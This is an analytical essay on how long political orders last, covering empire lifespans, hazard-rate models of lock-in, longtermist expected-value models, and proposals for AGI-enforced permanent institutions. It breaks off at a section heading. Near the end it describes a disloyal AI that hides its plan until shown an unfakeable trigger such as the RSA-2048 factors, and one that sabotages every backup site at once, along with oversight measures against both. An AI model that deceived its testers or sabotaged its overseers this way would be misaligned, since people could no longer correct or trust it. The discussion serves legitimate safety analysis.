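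Empires last longer than constitutions. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) examined 41 empires from about 3000 BCE to 600 CE and found that their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution. The risk of collapse therefore did not depend on age, so an empire that had stood for four centuries was as likely to fall in the next year as one that had stood for twenty years. The mean lifetime was about 220 years (Discover, *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*). At that rate, only about one empire in a hundred would reach a thousand years.

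*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023), a larger study than Arbesman's, found that a state's risk of ending does depend on its age. It applied survival analysis to two databases of premodern states, with 324 and 291 entries. The risk rose over the first two hundred years and then levelled off. Resilience, a website on the sustainability of societies, reports that the pattern was similar in both databases. Arbesman's sample of 41 empires could easily have been too small to show such a rise. It also consists of states that had already grown large, and they may have passed through their early years before anyone would have called them empires.

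Neither study found that states become less likely to end as they age. Some survived for millennia, but a constant risk would produce a few very old states by luck alone, just as a few people in a large crowd tossing coins will get ten heads in a row.

Lists of states are also subject to survivorship bias. *Cliopatria*, a 2025 database of political entities since 3400 BCE, compares the size and duration of nearly 700 large states, most of which lasted a few centuries. But the comparison includes only states that lasted at least fifty years, so an average taken from it would overestimate how long a new state is likely to last. Leaving out states that still exist would lead to an underestimate, because some of them will turn out to be the longest-lived.

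The result also depends heavily on which feature of an order one measures. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. However long a reign had already lasted, it had an even chance of ending within the next ten years. The office of emperor lasted for more than two thousand years, through the fall of many dynasties, so Chinese politics looks far more stable when measured by the office than by individual reigns.

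### Family fortunes and attitudes

Advantages can persist without anyone designing them to. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) used surnames to link taxpayers in Florence in 1427 with people living there in 2011. It found a long-run earnings elasticity of about 0.04, so a family whose presumed ancestors earned twice as much would earn about 3% more today. Wealth persisted more strongly than earnings. Their VoxEU summary, *What's your (sur)name?*, adds that people were more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths if their presumed ancestors had been.

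An effect of 3% is small, but it is surprising that any effect remains. If families passed on half of their relative advantage in each generation, less than a millionth would remain after twenty generations. For 0.04 to remain, they would have to pass on about 85% each time. The family links are uncertain, because people with the same surname may not be related, and families that died out or left Florence are missing from the data. Barone and Mocetti tested for both problems and say the results held. By their figures, advantages from 1427 have mostly disappeared, but far more slowly than economists would once have expected.

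The evidence on attitudes is more disputed. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns that had murdered their Jews during the Black Death, around 1349, with towns that had not. Nearly six centuries later, the towns that had done so saw more attacks on Jews in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi Party. The connection was weaker in towns with a strong tradition of long-distance trade, which suggests that contact with outsiders weakens such attitudes.

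The economist Morgan Kelly challenged this whole type of research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If a study covers 300 towns in 30 regions, and all the towns in a region are alike, it effectively has only 30 observations. A result that appears to be five standard errors from zero, which would be overwhelming evidence, is then only about 1.6 standard errors away and could easily be chance. Kelly re-examined 27 prominent studies, replacing the historical variable with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. In most of them, the noise often fitted the modern outcome better than the real historical variable did.

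Voigtländer and Voth also compared towns with their close neighbours, which should remove part of the problem. The Florence study mostly avoids it because it compares families within one city. But Kelly's results are a good reason to distrust any single claim that an attitude has lasted five hundred years, especially if the evidence is a pattern on a map.

### Four causes of past instability

Finnveden and colleagues list four causes that have brought down governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. They say the causes overlap and the list may be incomplete.

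Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, from 1933 to 1945. He had rivals in his own party murdered in 1934, in the Night of the Long Knives, and he survived a plot by army officers to kill him in 1944. But control at home did not protect the regime from the armies of the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, which ended it. Its commitment to conquest was always likely to unite other powers against it.

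Outsiders can also destabilise a regime without invading. In a 2008 chapter on totalitarianism cited by Finnveden and colleagues, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously "richer and happier". A world government would have no foreign rivals to invade it or to weaken its members' faith by comparison. Finnveden and colleagues point out that such a government has been technologically feasible only for a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

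Yet a regime without foreign rivals may still collapse from within. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates agrarian states in the Old World. About 30% of the simulated states collapsed from within, and other states annexed the rest. The largest empires, which had few rivals able to invade them, all collapsed from within. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions, under which population growth eventually leaves too few elite positions to go round. A modern state would not necessarily have that problem.

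Spain under Francisco Franco is a clear case of an order that ended through ageing and death. Franco stayed out of the Second World War, and no rebellion overthrew him. In 1969 he named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor, had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles, and told Spaniards that everything was "tied up, and well tied up". Franco died in November 1975, and his chosen successor did not preserve the regime. A year later Franco's parliament voted for a reform that led to free elections, and in December 1978 voters approved a democratic constitution.

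New technology can help an order's opponents more than its defenders. In 1415 the Church burned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus, and his movement remained largely confined to Bohemia. A century later Martin Luther made some similar criticisms, but by then Europe had printing presses, and his pamphlets spread across Germany before the authorities could stop them. The economist Jared Rubin estimated in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Kelly's criticism may also apply to this estimate, because it comes from comparing cities in different places.

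Finnveden and colleagues reply that such technologies matter only when the competing groups are fairly evenly matched, and that no invention would let a powerless faction overthrow a truly dominant one. The Reformation is consistent with this claim, but it shows how hard it is to recognise dominance in advance. The Church had no serious rival in western Europe in 1500, yet it depended on princes to enforce its rulings, and some of them later protected Luther.

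Rulers depend on their supporters in internal rebellions too. In December 1989, protests against the Romanian ruler Nicolae Ceaușescu spread from Timișoara to the capital. Soldiers at first fired on the crowds, but on 22 December the army changed sides, and three days later a firing squad executed Ceaușescu. In June of that year, Chinese troops had obeyed orders to clear Tiananmen Square, and the Communist Party remained in power. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish between rebellions that essential supporters join or don't oppose and rebellions that could succeed even if those supporters consistently opposed them. The Romanian rebellion was of the first type, which would disappear if a regime no longer needed human supporters.

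### Would dictators who never aged rule for much longer?

The evidence on ageing appears contradictory. Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. That figure is provisional, because his full results were still unpublished when Finnveden and colleagues cited them.

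It is still plausible, because rulers face many dangers besides old age. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently, by murder, by suicide or in battle. Chinese reigns ended at a constant rate, which also suggests that ageing was not the main influence on their length, since the risk of natural death rises steeply with age.

Even if the average gain is only four years, a few rulers could gain far more. Suppose that ending ageing made no difference to 95 dictators out of 100, because rivals or foreign armies would remove them anyway, and gave the other five an extra 80 years each. The average gain would be four years. Caplan's cases look like those five. Lenin, Stalin, Brezhnev, Andropov, Chernenko and Mao all died in office, though colleagues removed Khrushchev in 1964. The few rulers whom nobody could remove matter far more for lock-in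 than the average ruler does.

Caplan and Sandberg also measure different things. Sandberg estimates how long one person rules, while Caplan's claim is about how much a state's ideology changes. If one general overthrows another, a reign ends but policy may hardly change. Policy can also change a great deal after a single ruler dies. Khrushchev denounced Stalin within three years of Stalin's death, and China began its market reforms within three years of Mao's.

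Both claims could therefore be right, but we can't infer from either exactly what would happen if rulers stopped ageing. An old dictator's ambitious colleagues now have a reason to wait for him to die. If he were never going to die, some of them would probably try to remove him sooner. But a ruler who never became frail would give plotters fewer opportunities.

### Deliberate attempts to entrench an order

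Many rulers have tried to make their values permanent, and some partly succeeded. MacAskill's Forethought essay gives several examples, including the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. It has never returned as a major religion. But Innocent also wanted a united Church, and preventing new alternatives proved harder than destroying an existing one. Church unity survived for only about three centuries after the crusade began.

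MacAskill also mentions the English queens Mary I and Elizabeth I, who used similar methods for opposite causes. Mary burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died childless in 1558 after reigning for five years. Her half-sister Elizabeth outlawed the Mass, executed scores of Catholics and ruled for 44 years. The Church of England is still the established church, so Elizabeth's settlement has lasted more than four and a half centuries, though England long ago stopped punishing people for worshipping elsewhere. The result might well have been different had Mary lived as long as Elizabeth, so Elizabeth's methods alone don't explain her success.

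The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia tried to abolish religion and purge every opponent, and its rule lasted less than four years. Some officials it would have purged fled to Vietnam and returned with the Vietnamese army that overthrew Pol Pot in January 1979. Stalin's Great Terror, which MacAskill says killed around a million people, was more effective at keeping him in power, but it could not bind his successors.

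A more successful case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. They required regional lords to spend alternate years in the capital and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. They also banned Christianity and restricted foreign contact to a few ports, and Finnveden and colleagues note that guns almost disappeared. These measures countered several causes of instability at once, and the regime survived many successions. But after two and a half centuries, the order still depended on foreigners staying away. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers began to rearm, and the shogunate fell fifteen years later.

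Narrower rules can also endure. Mexico's constitution of 1917 limits presidents to one term, and no president has managed to break that limit. Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, but Elkins and colleagues describe how he abolished it in 1937. They attribute the survival of Mexico's limit to the legitimacy of the Mexican constitution. Self-interest probably helped too, since every politician who hoped to become president had a reason to make the incumbent leave.

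The American founders are MacAskill's most ambitious example. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years, and he thinks AI-enforced institutions might one day make them last much longer. But the constitution originally protected slavery, and later generations changed it profoundly. Historians can make almost any attempt at entrenchment look successful by deciding afterwards which part of it was essential. The founders have done well so far if the essential part was a general commitment to liberty, but they failed if their intentions included protecting slavery.

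These cases are also far from a random sample, because people remember a ruler who reshaped a country's religion for centuries and forget hundreds of local lords whose decrees lapsed when they died. Famous examples can't show how often such attempts succeed, and nobody has compiled a full list of them.

### What happens to the base rates if the causes disappear

Historical base rates are the best starting point for forecasting how long a new constitution or state will last if it faces the usual dangers. Anyone who expects an ordinary regime to last a thousand years needs a special reason to think it will last much longer than its predecessors. In forecasts of AI-enabled lock-in, the reason is that rulers might stop ageing, automate their armies and face no foreign rivals.

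MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and then settles. The comparison explains why past upheaval doesn't prove that upheaval will continue, but it isn't evidence that history will settle. A roulette ball stops because friction slows it down. Anyone forecasting lock-in has to identify something that would slow political change in a similar way, and show that it would be strong enough to stop it.

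The effect is hard to estimate from the historical data. Doctors can estimate how long people would live if nobody had cancer by removing the cancer deaths and calculating what the other causes would do. This works reasonably well if the causes are independent and the records are good, but neither is true of regimes. The First World War helped bring about the Russian Revolution of 1917, so a historian could attribute the fall of the tsar to foreign enemies or to rebellion. Removing one of these causes would also have changed the likelihood of the other.

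The records also include no regime that escaped all four causes. Tokugawa Japan came closer than most, but it lasted 265 years, only slightly longer than Arbesman's average empire. It still had mortal rulers and human soldiers, and it could not stop other countries from building steamships.

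## Mathematical models of permanence

The historical record can't show how long a regime would last without the usual causes of collapse, but mathematics can show how small its remaining risk would have to be. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, written λ, which is the chance per unit of time that something which has lasted so far will end. The chance of surviving until time t is then

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

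where the integral adds up all the hazard between the start and time t. Only this running total matters. A total of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival and a total of 10 leaves about 1 chance in 22,000, whether the danger came in one bad decade or a little at a time.

### Constant and falling hazards

Suppose an institution has a 1% risk of collapsing in each century. This would be safe by historical standards, since an empire with Arbesman's average lifetime of about 220 years has a risk of more than one in three per century. The chance that the institution lasts a million years, or ten thousand centuries, is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a risk of about 1 in 14,000 per century.

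With any constant hazard above zero, the total hazard grows without limit and the chance of survival falls toward zero. An order has some chance of lasting forever only if its hazard falls fast enough for the total over all future time to stay finite. A hazard can approach zero too slowly to meet this condition. The table compares four invented cases that all start at a hazard of 1% a year.

| Course of the hazard | Hazard after t years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years | Chance of lasting forever |
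|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 0.005% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls roughly in inverse proportion to time | 1% / (1 + t/100) | 9% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Falls roughly with the square of time | 1% / (1 + t/100)² | 40% | 37% | 37% |
| Halves every century | 1% / 2^(t/100) | 24% | 24% | 24% |

If the hazard falls in inverse proportion to time, the cumulative hazard grows logarithmically, slowly but without limit. If it falls with the square of time, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 1. A hazard that halves every century eventually becomes far lower than either, but it gives lower odds of permanence than the inverse-square case because it falls more slowly during the first five centuries, when nearly all the risk occurs.

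The hazard might never fall below some floor above zero. An institution that faced only a one-in-a-million risk each year would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million. Any such floor rules out literal permanence, but most forecasts of lock-in don't require permanence. Finnveden and colleagues claim millions of years and perhaps trillions, and they accept that even a dominant institution could meet a more powerful alien civilisation and would eventually run out of usable resources. A very low floor is enough for claims of this kind.

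In practice nobody knows the hazard, and this uncertainty can greatly change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that a new regime faces a hazard of 1% a year, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the hazard is only one in a million a year. The forecaster should average the regime's chances of survival under the two hazards, which gives it about a 10% chance of lasting a thousand years. Averaging the hazards instead would give about 0.9% a year, and a chance of survival of only about 1 in 8,000. The philosopher Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that uncertainty about a constant rate has the same effect as a rate that falls over time, because the longer something lasts, the more likely it is that the rate was low all along.

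The same forecaster should give the regime about a 4% chance of lasting a million years, almost all of it from the possibility that the hazard is tiny. A forecast of extreme durability therefore depends mostly on how much credence the forecaster gives to a tiny hazard. The forecaster can't get that credence from the formula or from the lifespans of past regimes, none of which had a hazard anywhere near that low.

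### Why a steady chance of lock-in leads to lock-in

An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. If the world's yearly chance of entering an absorbing state never falls below some fixed level above zero, however small, the world will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability of avoiding one is 37% over a thousand years and about 1 in 22,000 over ten thousand. MacAskill's comparison of history to a roulette wheel has the same structure, provided that history has absorbing states that correspond to the slots where the ball comes to rest.

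Extinction is probably the only clear example of an absorbing state, and even that is doubtful if another species could rebuild civilisation. A more realistic model allows the world to leave. Suppose that the world is either open or stable, that an open world becomes stable at a rate a, and that a stable world becomes open again at a rate b. In the long run the two flows must balance, so the share of time spent open multiplied by a equals the share spent stable multiplied by b. The long-run share of time in the stable state is therefore

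a / (a + b)

If the world has a 0.1% chance each year of entering the stable state (a) and a 0.0001% chance each year of leaving it (b), an open period lasts a thousand years on average and a stable period lasts a million. In the long run, the world therefore spends 99.9% of its time in the stable state. This state is "near-absorbing", meaning that the world can leave it but rarely does.

This result depends on several assumptions. The rates have to stay constant, regardless of what happened before. A world that leaves the stable state has to become open again rather than die out. Civilisation has to last for many millions of years to go through enough periods for the long-run average to mean much. The most important assumption is that a state with such a low exit rate exists, which critics of lock-in dispute.

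The assumption that the yearly chance of entering lock-in stays constant is also questionable. If safeguards steadily lowered that chance from 0.1%, halving it every century, the world would have an 87% chance of never locking in. But the safeguards would have to keep working and improving forever. Predicting a permanently open future is therefore also a forecast of permanence. It requires the yearly hazard of lock-in to have a finite total, just as predicting a permanent dictatorship requires a finite total for the hazard of its collapse.

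The entry rate also cannot have been 0.1% a year throughout recorded history, because the chance of getting through five thousand years without a lock-in would then have been less than 1%. Someone who uses a figure like this for the future needs a reason to think the rate has risen or will rise, and for most people in this debate that reason is AGI.

The two-state model does not determine which stable state the world reaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year brings a 0.06% chance of extinction, a 0.03% chance of a permanent dictatorship and a 0.01% chance of a permanent free constitution. If all three states are absorbing, the world has a 60% chance of ending in extinction, a 30% chance of ending in dictatorship and a 10% chance of ending under the free constitution. Halving all three rates would double the expected wait but leave these probabilities unchanged. To improve the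 odds, people would have to reduce one rate relative to the others.

If the states are only near-absorbing, exit rates matter as well. Suppose nine in ten stable periods were dictatorships lasting 10,000 years on average, and the tenth was an order lasting a million years. If open periods of a thousand years separated them, the world would spend about 91% of its time under the million-year order. Each arrangement's share of the time is proportional to how often it arises times how long it lasts on average, regardless of whether it is good. If the million-year order were only one stable period in a thousand, its share would fall to about 8%, and the dictatorships would take up most of the rest.

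### Lock-in escape velocity

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes how rulers might achieve a very low hazard in steps. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". At the start, the leaders would need only enough control to stay in power until they had better tools. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could therefore come well before the tools for lasting control exist, and that reaching escape velocity is probably already possible.

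He gives no failure rates, but the argument depends on them. If the stages double in length from 10 years, 20 stages cover about 10 million years. If the rulers have a 10% risk of failure at every stage, their chance of getting through all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Each further stage reduces that chance by a tenth, so it approaches zero.

Even a constant 10% risk per stage assumes a great deal of progress. Each stage is twice as long as the last, so the rulers must roughly halve their yearly risk each time. If the yearly risk stayed at its first-decade level, they would have only a 4% chance of completing five stages, or 310 years.

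Now suppose the risk halves with each stage, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on. The chance of getting through every stage is about 81%, and about half of the total risk of failure falls in the first 10 years. If the risk started at 50% instead, the chance would be about 29%. A ruler whose risk falls fast enough to make permanence possible can therefore still be quite likely to fail early.

The rulers have some chance of lasting forever if the failure risks at all the stages add up to a finite number and no single stage is certain to fail. If the sum is infinite, they have no chance. This is the same condition as for the hazard rate, applied to stages instead of moments. The term "escape velocity" fits because a rocket can escape from Earth for a similar reason: gravity weakens with the square of distance, so the energy needed to climb forever is finite. If gravity weakened only in inverse proportion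 to distance, no speed would be enough.

Whether the risks have a finite sum matters less over finite periods. At a constant 10% risk per stage, the rulers would still have a 1.5% chance of completing 40 stages, which cover about 11 trillion years. If the risk at stage n were 10% divided by n, the sum would be infinite and permanence impossible, yet the chance of completing those 40 stages would be about 65%. A critic who shows that the risks have an infinite sum has therefore refuted only the claim that the rulers will last forever. To refute the claim that they will last millions of years, the critic has to show that the risks over the first 20 or so stages add up to a large number.

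MacAskill's argument is strongest as an explanation of how power might grow from a modest start, but it doesn't show that the risks would fall. Rulers who use each period to improve their control also give their opponents time, and their successors might care less about entrenchment. Any reason to expect the risks to fall has to come from outside the model, for example from the engineering of AI systems.

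### The washing-out objection

A world can be in a stable state almost all the time even if nothing people do today makes a lasting difference. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state the washing-out objection as the hypothesis that the expected difference between one action and another shrinks with time, and may shrink so fast that near-term effects usually matter most. The expected difference can be small even when the actual difference is large. A driver who delays a stranger at a junction may change which children are born and so alter all later history, but since nobody can tell whether the change is for better or worse, its expected value is close to zero.

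Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some decisions wash out. Their reply is that others will not, if four conditions hold:

- There are at least two persistent states, meaning conditions in which the world can be expected to remain for an extremely long time once it enters them.
- These states differ significantly in value.
- The world is not yet in any of them but might settle into one in the foreseeable future.
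- People can do something now to make a better one more likely.

Their main example is the choice between human survival and extinction. They also describe futures under a superintelligent AI, which might have seized power or received it from an authoritarian leader who wanted his ideology to outlast him. In the two-state model, the first condition corresponds to a very low exit rate. The fourth condition is a separate claim about what people can influence, and proving that lock-in was coming would not establish it.

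### Tarsney's model

To work out how persistent the effects have to be, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which he estimates would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. The other, longtermist option is to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, making it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. He counts the benefits of this option only from that date.

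The benefits continue until what Tarsney calls an "exogenous nullifying event", after which it no longer matters whether the donor's money made a difference. There are two kinds. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the donor helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another species or an alien civilisation could have taken its place anyway. Tarsney uses r for the combined yearly rate of both. If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the longtermist option is

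EV = p · v · ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the amount by which the money raises the chance that civilisation exists at the start of the period, v is the value of one year of its existence, and T is the time until Earth becomes uninhabitable, which he sets at 500 million years. The term e^(−rt), the survival formula with a constant hazard, is the chance that no nullifying event has happened by time t. It works like a discount rate on the future.

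Tarsney deliberately chooses values unfavourable to the longtermist option. He assumes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that effort, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that each year of civilisation is worth 6 billion years of healthy life, about what he thinks it is worth today. On these figures, the longtermist option is better only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year, or one nullifying event in roughly 80 million years, which he considers an extremely demanding threshold.

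It is much easier to meet if people settle other stars. In Tarsney's second model, settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and the formula becomes

EV = p · ∫₀ᵀ (v + w · n(t)) e^(−rt) dt

where n(t) is the number of stars they have reached and w is the yearly value of each settled star. The volume of settled space grows with the cube of time, so surviving longer brings a far larger reward. The longtermist option now wins if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event in 7,400 years. Small changes in r matter enormously, because the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all time is 6/r⁴. In some ranges, cutting r to a tenth multiplies the expected value by about ten thousand.

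Tarsney thinks r could plausibly be below this second threshold, though this isn't obvious. Allowing for uncertainty, he finds that if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that r would then be no more than one in a million a year, the longtermist option is worth at least 47 times as much as the public health programmes. His main conclusion is that the case for the longtermist option is robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value, but may depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

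His results are also sensitive to the other inputs. In the Earth-bound model, if $1 million could reduce the risk by one in ten billion and civilisation became a hundred times as valuable as now, the threshold for r would rise to about 0.006 a year. The thresholds are therefore best read as illustrations of how persistence trades off against influence, not as estimates of how stable civilisation is.

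Tarsney's r includes events that would have brought about the same result anyway, which is the most useful feature of the model for lock-in. If reformers win a permanent constitutional right that would otherwise have arrived twenty years later, their effect lasts only twenty years, even if the right lasts forever. In the two-state model with a 0.1% chance of entering the stable state each year and a 0.0001% chance of leaving it, r is the sum of the two rates, about 0.1% a year. After ten thousand years, a world that started in the stable state and one that started open would be almost equally likely to be in the stable state. An action that only made lock-in happen sooner would by then have almost no remaining effect, but one that changed which stable state came first could matter for about a million years.

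Tarsney suspects that r is higher for reforming institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later generations can more easily undo reforms, or achieve them if earlier attempts fail. This seems right for ordinary reforms. An institution designed to prevent anyone from undoing its founders' choices would be an exception if it worked, but Tarsney's model can't show whether it would.

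### Thorstad's scepticism

Tarsney treats r as an input, and other philosophers doubt that it is often low. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that most actions show "rapid diminution": the probability of a long-term impact falls faster than the size of the impact grows. He illustrates this with a bell curve of possible impacts, centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the value of saving ten lives. The chance of an impact more than five times that size is less than one in a million, and astronomical impacts are so unlikely that they add almost nothing to the expected value.

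Much of the disagreement is therefore about the shape of the distribution. With a constant yearly hazard of 1%, the chance of survival falls exponentially over time and the expected lifetime is 100 years. With MacAskill's doubling stages and a constant 10% risk at each, the 12% chance of surviving for 10 million years alone adds more than a million years to the expected lifetime. Thorstad accepts that some actions have a real chance of large and persistent effects, but thinks such actions are rare.

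His evidence comes mostly from economic history. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas that suffered most and least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. This is good evidence that societies recover from shocks when people are free to rebuild, but much weaker evidence about an order that powerful people actively maintain, and almost no evidence about extinction. All of it comes from a world that was not locked in, so researchers can't use it to estimate the exit rate of a stable state that nobody has reached.

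Thorstad uses "washing out" only for a different problem, that possible good and bad effects cancel. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but it is still hard to say whether for the better. He argues that someone who knew nothing about an action's long-term value should treat benefits and harms as equally likely, and that weak evidence should change that view only slightly. Forecasting records give little reason for more confidence, since the few studies of forecasts over 20 to 30 years show mixed results and Thorstad knows of none over centuries outside narrow scientific fields.

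Cancellation is a serious objection to the claim that people can predictably improve the outcome, which is the fourth of Greaves and MacAskill's conditions. It doesn't count against the claim that lock-in will happen, because a world order could last for a billion years even if nobody today could tell whether it would be better than the alternatives. Greaves and MacAskill could reply that when the stakes are large enough, even a slight imbalance between good and bad effects outweighs any near-term benefit, but the smaller the imbalance, the more likely it is to be an error in the forecast.

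Thorstad accepts that some decisions may escape these problems. His example is the Space Guard Survey, in which the United States spent about $70 million tracking large asteroids near Earth. He estimates that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life saved, even if only 10¹³ people are still to come. But his assumptions imply about $42,000, since he gives a 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact this century and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction. The best short-term programmes save a life for less, at several thousand dollars, but the survey would be the better choice if the future population were a hundred times larger.

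By finding asteroids early, the survey is very unlikely to raise the risk of extinction unless someone misuses the technology for deflecting them. People who try to influence a lock-in of values can rarely be as confident that they won't make things worse, because they have to predict which values will last and whether those values will still be better than the alternatives in circumstances nobody has yet imagined.

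## Engineering arguments that an AI-run institution could last

Rulers can reach lock-in escape velocity only if their risk of losing power keeps falling, and the main argument that it could is about engineering. Finnveden and colleagues argue that, if AGI exists, people could preserve a detailed record of almost any values without losing information, and could staff an institution with AI systems that competently pursue those values. They also argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and armed it, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

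MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how a global hegemon (a country, company, alliance or world government) could make a constitution permanent. The hegemon would first align an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI the means to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places. From time to time, it would reload the original AGI to check that the systems doing the daily work had kept their goals as they learned. MacAskill compares this check to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

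### Storing a constitution for a billion years

A written constitution can't settle questions its drafters never considered. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technology raises, because they recorded too little of their thinking. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing whole minds. One option is whole-brain emulation, a digital copy of a human brain detailed enough to think as that person would. If that proved too difficult, an AGI could spend a long time discussing unusual cases with the institution's founders until it could predict their judgements. Some values rule out this approach, such as the belief that values shouldn't be locked in.

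A stored mind is a very long string of bits, and bits sometimes flip. Suppose that each bit in a computer's memory flips about once in 180 million years, a plausible rate for ordinary hardware. A single bit then has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. If the computer keeps three copies of every bit and resets them to the majority value once a day, an error survives only if two copies flip on the same day. Any given bit is then almost certain to last, but a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, would still pick up about two million errors over the billion years. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. More efficient codes need much less extra space.

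The AGI must also be able to think without errors building up from one step to the next. If a computation has w steps, a machine can perform each step on k separate pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. The chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially as k grows, roughly as e^(−ck) for some constant c. The chance of an error anywhere in the computation is then at most w · e^(−ck), and to keep it below some fixed level δ the machine needs

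k ≥ (1/c) · ln(w/δ)

The number of copies per step therefore grows with the logarithm of w, and the total work grows as w log w. If each piece of hardware makes a mistake once in a thousand steps, every two extra copies make a wrong majority about 250 times less likely. A computation a million times longer needs only five or six more copies of each step.

These results assume that the computer stores discrete numbers, as nearly all AI hardware does, and that errors occur independently. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also need copies in distant places. Suppose it has five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of destruction on any given day, and it replaces a lost site within a day. Over a billion years, the chance that all five are ever destroyed on the same day is about 0.04%.

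Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of the argument solid, and I agree as far as storage is concerned. But error correction protects only the bits. An AGI with perfectly preserved weights can still do something its founders would have hated when it meets a situation they never imagined. Storage also depends on the institution's staff to keep supplying electricity and replacing old machines, which the calculation assumes they will do.

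### Keeping the staff aligned

The argument requires only that aligned AI systems be at least as good at pursuing the institution's goal as a very capable and motivated person, and that any failures be accidental. The second condition matters more. Redundancy protects against accidents much better than against sabotage, because a disloyal system with enough access would attack all five sites on the same day.

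Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier alignment problem than AI companies do. AI of roughly human ability would be enough. The institution could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and its engineers could spend years studying a single design. The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly, since the alternative is handing power to successive generations of people whose values may differ even more from the founders'. Brain emulations would offer a shortcut, but copies of a person might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict.

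Even a well-aligned system might change over time. People's values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such shifts helped our ancestors survive. Developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals might be able to leave out most of these causes. The system would still have to learn about the world, and that learning could change its values. If its values were stored in a separate file that learning never changed, error correction would solve most of the problem. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AGI's might be too.

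In that case the institution could manage drift by resetting systems that do routine work to a tested state every day. Where a job needs long experience, such as scientific research, copies that had spent much less time on the subject could approve each new design before anyone used it. Many systems with slightly different backgrounds could vote, which would cancel out random changes. For the hardest questions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently, and have them debate the question.

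Ten thousand years after the founding, the AI systems that command MacAskill's constitutional army might come to believe that "citizen" excludes digital people. The court could run twenty copies of the original AGI, explain to each what a digital person is, and ask whether the founders would have agreed. If all the copies said no, the court would reset those systems.

The institution would also test its systems in simulated crises. Testers at least as capable as the system could find and remove any clue that would reveal the test. But they can't fake every situation. For example, they can't show a system the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, because nobody has found them. A disloyal AI system could behave perfectly until someone showed it those primes, which it could check by multiplying them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system closely whenever such an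 unprecedented input appears, or examining its internal computations for signs of the plan.

### Disasters and revolts

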